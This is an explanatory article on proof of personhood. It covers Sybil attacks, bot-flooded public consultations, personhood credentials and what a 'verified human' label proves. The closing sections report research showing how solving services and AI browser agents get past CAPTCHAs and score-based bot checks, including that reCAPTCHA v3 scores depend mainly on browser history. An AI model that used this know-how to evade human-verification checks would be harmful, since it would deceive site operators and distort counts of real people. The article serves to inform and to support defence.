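# Proof of Personhood: Can a System Reliably Tell Humans from Bots?

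## What is proof of personhood, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Proof of personhood, also called proof of humanity or proof of human, is evidence that a real human is behind an online account or request, without revealing which human. Usually the system also counts each person only once. Polling stations do something similar: they use an electoral roll to give each voter one ballot paper, and the ballot is secret, so nobody should later be able to match the paper to the voter. A website could use proof of personhood to give each person one vote or one free trial. Designers disagree about how to establish that someone is human and hasn't already been counted. Some start from iris scans, others from government documents or from networks of people who know each other.

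### A flooded consultation

In October 2023 the British government consulted the public on its plans to create a "smokefree generation" and reduce youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care attributed 76% of them to bots, programs that run automated tasks, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) gives the details, which the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore obtained through a freedom of information request. The department flagged 90,835 responses, leaving 27,921. None of the flagged responses contained free text. All but two answered only three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Counting the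 flagged responses would have changed the headline result, but the department excluded them and the ban went ahead.

Nobody has established who sent the responses, or whether one party sent them all. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's sorting. The uniform pattern makes the sorting plausible, but a campaign that used social media to steer real people to three questions might produce a similar pattern. The flagged respondents said they had heard of the consultation on social media. If the department was wrong about 1% of them, it discarded the views of about 900 citizens.

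An American case shows what a single operator can do. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, took comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million were fake, and that a broadband industry campaign had paid for millions of those, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reported. Another 7.7 million apparently came from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*

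Making every respondent open an account would not have shown either agency how many people had responded, because one person can open a thousand accounts and choose a password for each. Email providers give out addresses for free, and many honest people have several. Phone numbers and payment cards cost something, which may well deter a prankster but would hardly deter an industry with a market to defend. At a hypothetical ten pence per phone number, 90,835 of them would cost about £9,000. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) objects to anchoring a person to an account or a phone number because the signal costs an attacker the same as it costs a user. Card checks also exclude people who have no card, and they give the site a payment record that can be traced to a name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) lists phone, email and card checks among the defences that often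 fall short on robustness, inclusion or privacy.

### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence or benefits meant for many. The name goes back to a 1973 book about a woman with multiple personalities. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, brought it into computer science. The paper was about peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files and run calculations for one another. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several machines so that one malicious machine cannot destroy it, but this protection fails if the copies are all on one machine posing as several.

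Douceur imagined a computer that knows the other participants only through their messages. To check that two identities belong to different parties, it can ask a trusted agency, run its own test, or rely on identities it has already accepted. Douceur then removed the agency and asked how well the other two methods work.

A test can show that two parties are distinct only if it demands something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. But if an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the network wants to admit, the attacker can pass the test ρ times. If a puzzle is easy enough for an old phone to solve in a minute, a rented data centre can solve it thousands of times in that minute. The network must also test everybody at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass under new names without limit.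 No public website can test everybody at once, since newcomers arrive every day.

Vouching works no better. If the network accepts anyone for whom q existing identities vouch, an attacker who has obtained q identities can use them to vouch for any number of invented ones. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine in the network can present a different identity to each group of q participants. With 10,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that attacker gets 1,000 identities. The number of fake identities grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so a network that can survive a third of its identities being fake can survive only one attacker among every 3,000 participants.

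Without a central authority that certifies identities, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly identical resources, they all test every newcomer at the same time, and the number of participants who must vouch for a newcomer exceeds the number who are dishonest. Douceur argued that nobody can justify or achieve these conditions in a large system.

The proof does not cover schemes in which people turn up in person, because its model excludes direct physical links between participants. Douceur remarked that earlier work on establishing people's identities online generally depended on some meeting in the physical world.

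A system can rely on a central authority without appearing to have one. A network that tells its members apart by internet address relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses, whether or not its designers notice. A site that asks for a phone number relies on the phone companies, which never promised to give each person only one. Limiting each person to one identity is the hard part. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out, certification works only if the authority assigns each party exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no method for doing so. Proof of personhood is an attempt to provide that method for people.

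### Issuers, holders and verifiers

Most designs involve three parties. An issuer checks people and grants them credentials, a holder keeps a credential (typically on a phone), and a verifier is the site that asks for proof of it. The issuer checks each person once, at enrolment, and the holder may then use the credential many times a day.

Adler and colleagues call such a credential a personhood credential if it meets two requirements. First, the issuer gives at most one to each eligible person. Second, nobody can trace its use, because the holder uses a different pseudonym at each site, and the issuer and the sites cannot connect these pseudonyms even if they pool their records. A state could, for instance, offer one credential to each person with a tax number without being able to see where people use it.

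If the vaping consultation had worked this way, a respondent would have enrolled with an issuer months or years earlier. The department's website, as verifier, would have requested proof of a credential, and the respondent's phone would have sent a cryptographic proof and a pseudonym for that consultation. A second response from the same credential would have carried the same pseudonym, so the website could have rejected it. The department would not have learned anyone's name. A party that wanted 90,835 votes would have needed access to 90,835 people's credentials, which are much harder to collect than email addresses, though people can lend or sell them.

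In August 2024, Adler and colleagues based their case for proof of personhood on AI being unable to pass for a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. Both claims are about what AI could do at that time, so whoever runs such a system has to keep checking that they still hold.

A credential system can make two kinds of error. Wrongful refusal is turning away a real, eligible human. A ticket site, for example, may lock out a student in a dormitory because she shares a network address with hundreds of neighbours and their burst of requests looks like a bot's. Wrongful admission is letting in a bot or a person who has already enrolled, such as a man who uses a second email address to claim a shop's new-customer discount again. Making any given check stricter reduces wrongful admissions but increases wrongful refusals. A claim that a system "stops 99% of bots" is therefore of little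 use unless its maker also discloses how many humans it stops.

### Neighbouring checks

Identity verification establishes who someone is, as when a bank inspects a customer's passport. It would have reduced the flood of responses, but it would also have attached a legal name to every citizen's opinion on vaping. National identity cards mostly serve to verify identity. Estonians can sign contracts online with theirs, but, as Adler and colleagues note, the system does not try to conceal which cardholder is signing.

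Authentication happens at login, when a site checks that whoever is logging in controls the account. Someone with a thousand accounts can pass this check for every one of them, so better passwords and security keys protect accounts from thieves but don't limit how many accounts anyone has.

Detection of AI-generated content examines the text or image instead of its sender. It would not have helped in the British case, where the flagged responses contained no text. In California, Government Technology reported, public records show that more than 20,000 comments against a clean-air proposal came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Establishing whether software wrote those comments would not settle whether 20,000 residents stood behind them, since a resident may sincerely hold a view that a program phrased. Porcelli concedes that, under his own design,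 a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote. Proof that a human once enrolled does not establish that this human is present now, approved the action or wrote the words.

### How the idea developed

The cryptography behind proof of personhood dates back to the 1980s, when David Chaum devised blind signatures, with which a bank could sign a digital coin without being able to recognise it later. He also proposed credentials that people could show without identifying themselves. These protected privacy but did not by themselves stop anyone from enrolling twice. In 2008 Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss suggested pseudonym parties, where people gather in many places at the same hour and each receives one token, because nobody can be in two places at once. Douceur had thought simultaneous testing impracticable for computers on a network, but it is feasible for people meeting in person. In 2014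 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, listed a "unique identity" system among the open problems of his field. Cryptocurrencies give influence to whoever has the most computing power or money, and Buterin wanted a way to count people instead. Maria Borge and colleagues, Ford among them, coined the term "proof of personhood" in 2017 for a cryptocurrency built on pseudonym parties. In August 2024 Adler and colleagues extended the idea beyond cryptocurrency, presenting it as a defence against AI-powered deception, with governments as possible issuers. The definition is still changing. Most designs do not try to prove reputation, but *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) asks for evidence of a "real, unique, and reputable" human, and bases reputation on credentials that people issue to one another.

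### Why demand has grown

Douceur's paper opens with a quotation from the media scholar Judith Donath, who mentions a claim that only "time and energy" limit how many personas someone can maintain online. That limit was real for a long time. Adler and colleagues observe that deceptive campaigns relied on human labour, which limited their scale and quality, and that AI loosens this constraint by making fake users cheaper and more convincing. Porcelli cites an experiment in which judges who conversed with both a person and a language model took the model for the human 73% of the time. Puzzles meant to stop programs have also become less effective.

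People often cite traffic statistics as evidence that bots are taking over, but these figures need careful reading. Cloudflare (2025), which carries traffic for millions of websites, found in its annual review that humans made 47% of requests for web pages on 2 December 2025. Non-AI bots made 44%, and AI bots and Google's crawler made the rest. The balance varied widely during the year, and in early June non-AI bots alone were 25 percentage points ahead of humans. The *Bad Bot Report* (2026) from Thales, the security company that owns the bot-blocking firm Imperva, also puts human traffic at 47% for 2025, with 40% from "bad" bots and 13% from benign ones. In the same series, the human share was 63% in 2019.

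The agreement on 47% is partly luck, because the two firms count different things. Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99 for how likely it is to come from a human and, according to its *Bot classes*, counts anything below 30 as a bot. Its published shares are therefore based on guesses, which count some humans as bots and some bots as humans. Thales counts the traffic it observes at its own customers and sorts bots by purpose, classing them as "bad" if they commit fraud, extract data or disrupt services. It says it can identify AI programs only if they declare themselves or trigger an alert.

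Whether bots or humans appear to generate more web traffic can depend on what is counted. In June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had overtaken humans, and Tyson (2026), in *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*, gave the split as 57.5% to 42.5%. News reports called this a first, although Cloudflare's own review had shown bots ahead for much of 2025. Prince called the data rough, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), a weaker source with somewhat inconsistent dates, drew a bot share of about 35% from the same Cloudflare service, most likely because it counted requests of every kind. A person's browser fetches dozens of images and scripts along with each page, while many crawlers fetch only the page,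 so counting every request raises the human share.

Both firms sell bot defences, and Thales's report repeatedly recommends its own product, so neither has a commercial reason to undercount bots. A larger problem is that their figures count requests rather than people. A search engine's crawler may fetch a million pages without pretending to be a person, while a false account may need only a few requests to cast a vote. Figures on accounts measure the Sybil problem more closely. Porcelli reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, estimates that duplicates make up roughly a tenth of the accounts active on its services each month, and false accounts roughly another 4%. Meta has to estimate because no count of users certified as people exists yet.

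## What does "human" mean in these systems, and is the definition circular?

The value of a count of users certified as people depends on what the certificate proves. Suppose a woman enrolls with an issuer and stores her personhood credential on her phone. She tells her AI assistant to follow the town council's consultation on bus routes and to comment if anything affects her street. While she is asleep, the council publishes a new map. The assistant reads it, writes a comment against moving a stop, and posts it with a proof of her credential. The council's website labels the comment "verified human".

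That label could stand for any of five claims, and in this case they come apart.

| Claim | What it states | The comment at 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Humanness | The issuer enrolled a human | Holds |
| Uniqueness | The issuer enrolled her only once | Holds, if the issuer's check for repeats worked |
| Presence | She is here now | Fails |
| Authorisation | She approved this action | Doubtful |
| Authorship | She made this content | Fails |

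Humanness and uniqueness are facts about enrolment, so nothing that happens overnight can change them. Uniqueness may even work against her, because if she wakes up, dislikes the assistant's argument and writes her own comment, the website will reject it as her second. Uniqueness also holds only within each issuer, which the label does not show. The one-credential rule of Adler and colleagues applies to each issuer separately, so if the council accepts three issuers, she could comment three times.

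The website cannot tell when the person is absent, and Porcelli accepts this by design. In that system, a browser presents single-use anonymous tokens, which show that a person vouches for the browser but not that this person is the one reading. No party can distinguish the person from a program that uses their tokens. This would matter more to some sites than to others. A dating site may want to forbid its members from handing their conversations to an AI, but Adler and colleagues expect it to have trouble catching a member who does so after signing up. It would have to look for signs such as activity at all hours of the day.

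Whether she gave authorisation is debatable, because she approved commenting in general but never saw these four paragraphs, much as a manager approves a secretary's routine letters. Her standing instruction may well be enough if the council wants to know how many residents the new map affects, but not if it wants their considered opinions. The website could require a fingerprint on her phone before every comment. That would provide some evidence of presence and authorisation, but none of authorship, because she could approve the assistant's text without having written any of it.

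A customer can't tell from the phrase "Proof of Human" or "proof-of-personhood" which of the five claims a product supports. Roundtable, which sells human verification, launched a "Proof of Human" service in the summer of 2025. According to Agrawal's *Proof of Human as a research agenda, not a product feature*, the company took the concept behind "proof-of-personhood", a phrase Agrawal associates with iris scans, and rebuilt it on psychology, neuroscience and other fields.

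### Is a human just whoever passes?

The claim that a user is human may be circular, though it looks like the simplest of the five. If a site defines a human as whoever passes its test, then by that definition a bot that passes is human and a person who fails is not.

Brian Justie's *Bot or Not*, in Real Life, traces the early puzzles for telling humans from bots to AltaVista, a 1990s search engine that let anyone submit links and soon filled up with spam from simple scripts. Its engineers had noticed that their office scanner struggled with smudged and skewed print, so they made each submitter retype some warped letters. The software classified anything that could retype them as human, which would include a program that learned to read and exclude a blind person. The engineers presumably had the ordinary idea of a human and used retyping as a sign of one, but they built only the retyping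 test into the software.

Justie argues that the category has since become vaguer. From 2013 Google showed fewer puzzles and relied more on background analysis, which probably uses a visitor's network address, cookies, mouse movements and click history. A Google product manager wrote that year that the distorted letters served "less as a test of humanity" than as a way to draw out cues. In Justie's account, such a system no longer sorts humans from bots. It treats every visitor as a producer of more human-like or more bot-like data and checks for departures from a statistical norm.

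This is a more serious problem than programs being able to solve puzzles. A puzzle has a right answer whoever solves it, but what counts as "human-like" depends on how somebody sorted earlier visitors into humans and bots. If an earlier version of the same system sorted them, its mistakes are now part of the norm. Real people can also fail to fit the norm. Justie mentions teenagers in Arizona who joined a conservative social media campaign with explicit instructions to mimic bots. Their leader later insisted that they were real people who sincerely held those beliefs.

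Test designers can avoid the confusion by stating what a pass shows. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) describes a test of whether an artificial character behaves consistently with its own history. It states that passing does not show, among other things, that the character is human or has moral personhood.

A similar doubt applies to personhood credentials, although they don't depend on a puzzle. Adler and colleagues define such a credential as one certifying that an issuer "believes its holder to be a real person". The issuer may believe this because the holder showed a passport. The passport office believed that she was real because she had a birth certificate, and the registrar issued the certificate because a parent or a hospital reported a birth. Security researchers call such papers "breeder documents" because people use them to obtain other documents. Other issuers admit a newcomer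 because people they already trust vouch for her, but they have to choose the first trusted people in some other way, for example from identity documents or at a meeting in person.

This is a regress rather than a circle, provided that it ends with someone who saw the newborn. It would become a circle if an adult without a birth certificate could get one by showing a passport. Its length is a weakness either way, because if a clerk registers a birth that never happened, every later office can do its job correctly and still certify a person who doesn't exist.

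Identity documents record that someone is a person but do not make them one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a paper on legal rights for AI, notes that states usually recognise people by issuing birth certificates and sometimes withhold or withdraw that recognition, but "a state cannot unmake personhood". Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. An issuer that requires documents cannot enrol these people, even though they are human.

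The definition does become circular when a system's error rate is measured against its own decisions. Suppose a site admits 900 visitors and refuses 100, but 40 of those admitted are bots and 30 of those refused are people. The site has then refused 30 of 890 people, or 3.4%, and admitted 40 of 110 bots, or 36%. The owner can calculate these rates only with a separate list of who was human. If the site's own log is the only list, everyone admitted counts as human and everyone refused counts as a bot, so both error rates are zero, as they would be even if the site had decided by coin toss.

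### Where an outside check exists

The definition of "human" is therefore not circular, but some of the statistics are. Defenders of the statistics can reply that many accepted measurements rest on a convention. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. The cylinder's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, but physicists could still tell that something was wrong because its mass and those of its official copies drifted apart by around 50 millionths of a gram over a century. The convention did no harm while physicists could compare the cylinder with something else, and they eventually replaced it. A check on humans can be defended in the same way only if there is something else to compare its results with.

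Researchers who study a puzzle in a laboratory can recruit the people and run the programs themselves, so they know which is which without relying on the puzzle. Their error rates hold for those people and programs, but a live site also receives programs that nobody has studied, which their operators chose because they get past the puzzle.

Physical gatherings allow a check that outsiders can carry out. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, describes how this would work at a pseudonym party, where each person gets one token. At a small party, the organiser scans a code from each person's phone and sends everyone the resulting list. The attendees count everyone in the room and sign the list if its length matches their count. Anyone who sees the organiser scan the same person twice, or who cannot find her token on the list, can object and refuse to sign. With several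 hundred people, the organiser closes the doors of a lobby at a fixed time, then lets people out one by one and scans each of them once, while a public display shows the running total and anybody may film.

The witnesses need no theory of what a human is, since they recognise one on sight. Their check of humanness and uniqueness is about as independent of the software as a check can be. But it covers only the gathering they attended, so someone in Lyon who wants to trust a list from Lima has to rely on other people's testimony and videos. It also doesn't establish who holds a token after the gathering, since attendees may pass theirs to someone else.

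Another method is to contact a sample of the supposed people and ask them. Southern California's air quality agency tried this with the comments submitted through CiviClick against its clean-air proposal. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency asked people whether they had submitted a comment or authorised someone else to send one. It was sensible to ask about authorisation rather than authorship, because the question did not depend on whether CiviClick had used AI in the campaign, which its founder denies.

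Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 people and only five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample of all the commenters, the share of letters sent without the named person's knowledge could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because invented people can't reply and real people are often too busy to. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion. The emails themselves gave its staff stronger grounds for suspicion. Several that appeared to come from different individuals had the same CiviClick address, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

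A low response rate is a fault of execution that persistent phone calls or home visits might have fixed. A site that scores anonymous traffic can't follow up this way, because it doesn't know whom it turned away. Credentials that protect privacy well make this harder, because an issuer may deliberately keep no record linking a credential to its holder. Porcelli points out that each site can count its own visitors, but that nobody can turn those counts into a number of people without linking visits across sites, which the design prevents. The only system-wide figure is the number of people enrolled, which comes from the issuers.

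Any audit of such a system has to happen at enrolment. Before discarding applicants' details, an issuer could have an outside examiner re-inspect every hundredth applicant in person. The issuer could then estimate how many invented people get through, but not how many real people never apply because they lack the documents.

### Biological, legal and moral persons

"Proof of personhood" is a slightly misleading name, because most of these systems try to certify what the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke called a "man" rather than a "person". Locke used "man" for a living body of a certain form and "person" for a thinking being that can regard itself as the same self at different times and places. He held that people would still call a creature of human shape a man if it had no more reason than a cat, and that a parrot that could philosophise would still be a parrot. Iris scanners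 and headcounts check for a living human body, and a birth certificate records the birth of one. None of these methods tests how well the applicant reasons. Behavioural tests are the exception. They infer that an applicant is human from how it performs, so a sufficiently capable non-human can pass them.

Ford wants someone who has lost all her documents, her possessions and even her memory to be able to rebuild her digital personhood from scratch, which fits the bodily reading. After total amnesia, she might no longer be the same person on Locke's account, but she is still the same human being and still entitled to one credential. The practical difficulty is cancelling her old credential when she cannot remember having it.

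Adler and colleagues explicitly use "person" to mean a human being. They acknowledge that lawyers use the word for any being the law regards as capable of rights or duties, which can include a company, and that moral philosophers may extend it to other animals. They say their usage implies no view on whether future AI systems should count as moral persons or receive legal personhood.

The moral question is open, and philosophers disagree about what would settle it. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) defines a person as an entity that deserves the same kind of moral consideration as an ordinary human being. An AI's personhood is debatable if, on the available evidence, it is reasonable to think that the AI might be a person and also reasonable to think that it might fall far short. *Artificial Persons* (2026) starts from John Rawls's conception of the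 person, which was meant to be acceptable to citizens who disagree about minds and souls. Rawls's definition does not explicitly mention sentience, the capacity to feel, and the paper argues that this leaves room for artificial persons, although their claims on others would differ considerably from ours. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers and may separate, so an AI could receive some without the rest.

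None of these positions would make a personhood credential false. If the sleeping woman's assistant turned out to be a moral person, it still would not be a human whom an issuer had enrolled. The council might then be treating it unfairly by accepting comments only from humans, but that would be an objection to the council's rule. A change in the law could do more damage if an issuer had promised one credential to each legal person. Such an issuer would already have to admit companies, and one person can register a great many of them. It would also have to admit AI systems if a legislature ever recognised them as legal persons.

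*A Pragmatic View* raises a different concern, that the technical sense of "human" may displace the moral one. It imagines a society in which people must pass a biometric check to vote, bank, sign a document or hold a secure conversation, and in which someone's worth as an artist or a friend matters less than their ability to pass a scan. It argues that treating a person with dignity requires attention to a great deal of context, whereas biometric verification is "a thin technical act" that only confirms uniqueness. It also warns that poor people may sell their credentials to wealthy AIs, and that others may then regard all poor people as less authentic.

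*A Pragmatic View* presents these forecasts as scenarios, but a more modest version of the criticism already applies. A site that displays "not human" after a failed check makes a claim that its evidence cannot support. The failed check shows only that the site did not verify the visitor, and the site could just as easily display "not verified".

### Hard cases

Jennifer Wexton, a congresswoman from Virginia, lost the ability to speak clearly to a neurological disorder. For an interview described in The Columbian's *A neurological disorder stole her voice*, she typed her answers, arranged the text with a stylus and pressed play, and an AI program spoke the words in a copy of her own voice. All five claims hold here. She was there, she chose to speak, and the words were hers. But a detector of synthetic speech would correctly classify the sound as machine-made. Adler and colleagues describe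 a hypothetical man in her position whose calls to customer support keep getting flagged as a scammer's, and suggest that a personhood credential would let him show that he is real.

Authorship, then, has to be about the words rather than the voice, but it still comes in degrees. A man who types "angry, bus stop, my mother's hip" and lets a program turn it into a letter falls somewhere between Wexton, who typed every word, and the woman asleep in bed. No credential could show how much of that letter is his.

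Infants are human and unique from birth, and *The Full Rights Dilemma* leans towards treating every human being as a full moral person from that moment. But infants cannot approve anything, so if an issuer gave them credentials, a couple with three small children would control five credentials. That may be right for a benefit due to each child but not for a vote, so a site that runs votes needs an age requirement as well as proof of personhood.

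An adult under guardianship raises the same problem with more at stake. Ford writes that only death or permanent incapacitation should deprive anyone of digital personhood. Under that rule, a man with advanced dementia would lose his, although he is still human, can own property and is owed moral consideration. Ford has voting in mind, where the rule is at least arguable, but it conflates whether someone is human with whether he can take part in a decision. If the credential is for claiming one food parcel per person, the man's dementia is no reason to refuse him. His guardian could claim it for him, in which case humanness and uniqueness would be properties of the man, while the guardian would supply presence and authorisation. The site would also be right to give the guardian a parcel of her own, even though she made both claims.

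When a holder dies, the claim of humanness remains true, since the issuer did enrol a human. The holder can no longer be present or authorise anything, but the credential still works for whoever has the phone. The number of dead holders can be large. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, has about 1.34 billion live holders. By February 2026 UIDAI, the authority that runs it, had deactivated over 25 million numbers belonging to dead people (*Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated*, 2026). That is roughly one for every 54 live holders. Ten weeks earlier UIDAI (2025) had reported over 20 million, so it was probably still working through a backlog.

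The authority found these deaths in outside lists, including those of the Registrar General, the states, the food ration system and a social assistance programme, because stored fingerprints could not have revealed them. It also lets families report a death. It can match the lists to its own records because an Aadhaar number identifies its holder. An issuer that kept no names could not check its holders against a death register. It would have to let every credential expire after a while and make the living renew theirs, which is one reason Adler and colleagues require either expiry or regular re-authentication.

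Adler and colleagues note that before AI, false personas often belonged to workers in low-wage countries who were paid to run many at once. A limit of one account per person would prevent that, but a company could still pay 500 people to post one scripted message each. Every one of those workers is human, enrolled once, present at the keyboard and willing to post. Authorship fails if they paste the script and arguably holds if they rephrase it. Readers are misled in both cases because they take a paid opinion for a sincere one, and none of the five claims covers sincerity.

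The law treats a company as a person, but Porcelli's design does not. European rules define one set of identification data for natural persons, meaning human beings, and another for legal persons, such as companies, and the design accepts only the first. A bakery that wanted a verified account would need an employee to vouch for it with her own credential. The account would then count as hers, and the bakery would need someone else to vouch for it when she left.

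## Can a test of behaviour still tell a human from a program?

Most websites that want to keep bots out set the visitor a small task or observe how the visitor uses the page, rather than ask for a credential. They infer from this whether a human is there. The result applies to one visit and supports at most two of the five claims, humanness and presence. It can't support uniqueness, because one person can pass the test many times.

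The best-known behavioural test is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Luis von Ahn and three colleagues set out its logic in 2003. A program picks a word, turns it into a distorted image and asks the visitor to type the word. The program may be unable to read the image, but it can mark the reply because it chose the word. The task has to be easy for people and hard for computers. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) attributes the method's later troubles to improvements in AI, which meant the task was no longer hard for computers.

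*How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) likens CAPTCHAs to cryptography. A CAPTCHA is safe while nobody has taught a computer to do its task, just as a cipher is safe while nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem with realistic resources. But many researchers were trying to teach computers those tasks for other reasons. Software that can read smudged print or spot a bus is useful to libraries and carmakers, so these puzzles were always likely to stop working eventually.

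### Paid solvers and trained programs

A CAPTCHA can fail even if no program can solve it, because a program can forward it to a paid human. By 2010, solving CAPTCHAs for pay was an industry. *How Secure is Your Website?* summarises a study from that year in which Marti Motoyama and colleagues tested eight solving services on CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites. Porcelli puts the market's lowest price at one dollar per thousand CAPTCHAs solved. At that price, a CAPTCHA on the vaping consultation would have added about $91 to the cost of the 90,835 flagged responses. In 2019, another team confirmed 152 solving services worldwide, and most of those it tested solved between 80% and 95% of image puzzles.

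Software caught up with the paid workers. By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 1,400 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, had each solve ten CAPTCHAs, and compared the results with published figures for bots.

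| Puzzle | People: time | People: accuracy | Bots: time | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 s | 50–84% | under 1 s | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% | 17.5 s | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% | 14.9 s | 98% |

The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table because the bot figures come from earlier papers that used other puzzles under other conditions. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues showed each image to three people and counted how often at least two of them typed the same thing, rather than checking their answers against the correct text. Agreement averaged 65%, but 85% when capitalization was ignored, so part of the bots' lead comes from differences in capitalization. On reCAPTCHA's images, the bot was only four percentage points ahead and no faster than many people. By 2023, programs were well ahead of people on text and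 at least level with them on images.

The study also depended on knowing that its participants were people. Searles and colleagues cite earlier research that found no sign of bots on the marketplace, which is reasonable evidence. They add that every participant had solved ten CAPTCHAs, which would be harder for a bot, but this conflicts with the paper's own table, in which bots did better than people. The solving times may also make people look slightly faster than they are, because they exclude those who gave up. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of the 574 people who started abandoned the task, even though they forfeited their pay. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed over 3,600 users of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months, concluded that websites should stop using it.

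A year later, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, tested a program on the same product, which asks visitors to pick out, for example, every square containing a traffic light. The program passed every time, while earlier ones had passed 68% to 71% of the time, and it needed no more rounds than people did, within statistical error. They also found evidence that Google's verdict relied heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history, so the image puzzle may have mattered less than that data.

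### From puzzles to scores

Puzzles drive customers away, so companies had a reason to replace them with checks that nobody notices. These checks combine several signals, each of which measures something much narrower than whether the user is human.

A network address shows which network a visitor is using, and a site can look up whether abuse has come from there before, but it can't distinguish between people who share the address. The site can also track mouse movements and keystrokes, since a person's hand wanders and hesitates while a crude script jumps straight to the button. Inspecting the browser can reveal traces of automation software, and cookies and logins show how long the browser has been used in an ordinary way. A program could do everything these checks look for. The site infers that a visitor is human because most bots so far have looked different.

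Scoring is now more common than puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one of four leading bot checks on the landing pages of 35,786 of about 350,000 popular websites. The true number is higher, since sites tend to put such checks on their sign-up and payment pages. About two-thirds of the 35,786 sites used reCAPTCHA v3, which gives each session a score between 0.0 and 1.0 and never shows a puzzle. The site's owner decides what to do with the score, and Google's default threshold is 0.5. Cloudflare's Turnstile also works in the background, mainly by examining the browser, and may show a box to tick.

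### What got through in 2026

Ousat and colleagues built seven login pages, each with a different check or setting, and left them on the public web for more than eight months before trying to get in. They used seven commercial solving services and, separately, AI agents that operate a browser on their own. They counted a service's attempt as a success only if the check's vendor accepted the result.

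Each service solved reCAPTCHA v2 on all 100 attempts, and the six that handled Turnstile did the same. Only two handled hCaptcha. On its harder setting, one succeeded every time and the other 58% of the time. Against reCAPTCHA v3, success rates ranged from zero to 63%, with an average of 23%. Several services took 40 to 90 seconds per attempt, which is consistent with human workers, so these results do not prove that software can solve every test. Whether software or a person solves the test makes little difference to a site's owner, since the bot gets in either way.

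The six off-the-shelf agents did less well. One refused to fill in the forms, and another failed all 20 attempts on every page. Agents with a built-in puzzle solver often passed the puzzles, but only one agent passed reCAPTCHA v3 consistently. Ousat and colleagues then held each agent fixed and changed only the browser it worked in. The v3 score depended on the history attached to the browser. Every agent scored 0.1 without a long record of ordinary use. With one, each scored between 0.7 and 1.0 whenever it finished the login, however it typed or clicked. Turnstile's results depended on how the agent's software controlled the browser, and the history made no difference. Neither product measured whether a visitor was human, or even whether it behaved like a human in general. The experiment included no human users, so it does not show how often any of the checks wrongly refuse people.

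*HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification") is more encouraging for defenders. In it, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight general-purpose AI models ten kinds of puzzle in a simulated browser. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% on clean pages, 79% on pages cluttered with distractions and 62% on harder puzzles. In a further round, an answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. On the eight kinds of puzzle that allowed this check, Opus's score fell from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

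The gap between the two studies has several causes. HLL tested general models with no special tools for puzzles, and such agents also did badly in *Broken Gates*. An abuser can buy a specialised service instead, and needs to pass only the target site's puzzle, rather than do well on average across ten kinds. HLL's strictest condition also uses the researchers' own rule about valid clicks and drags, which may be tougher than what commercial sites enforce. Finally, the simulation left out browser history, the signal that mattered most to reCAPTCHA v3.

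Some of HLL's figures look unreliable. GPT-5.4 solved slider puzzles 68.5% of the time on clean pages and 100% on cluttered ones, although clutter should not help. Developers have since released stronger models than the eight HLL tested. More seriously, the main results include no people, so we can't tell how many humans the strictest rule would refuse. Song and colleagues still show that getting the right answer and getting it in a human-looking way are separate skills, and that in early 2026 general models were much better at the first.

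Defenders can also change the puzzles. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) simulated a year in which a CAPTCHA's operator altered its images every month to confuse a solver that learns from use. The solver started with 85.4% accuracy across 16 kinds of object and recovered in every round. Recovery was sometimes only partial. In one experiment, altered images cut one component's accuracy from 83% to zero, and it climbed back to 65%.

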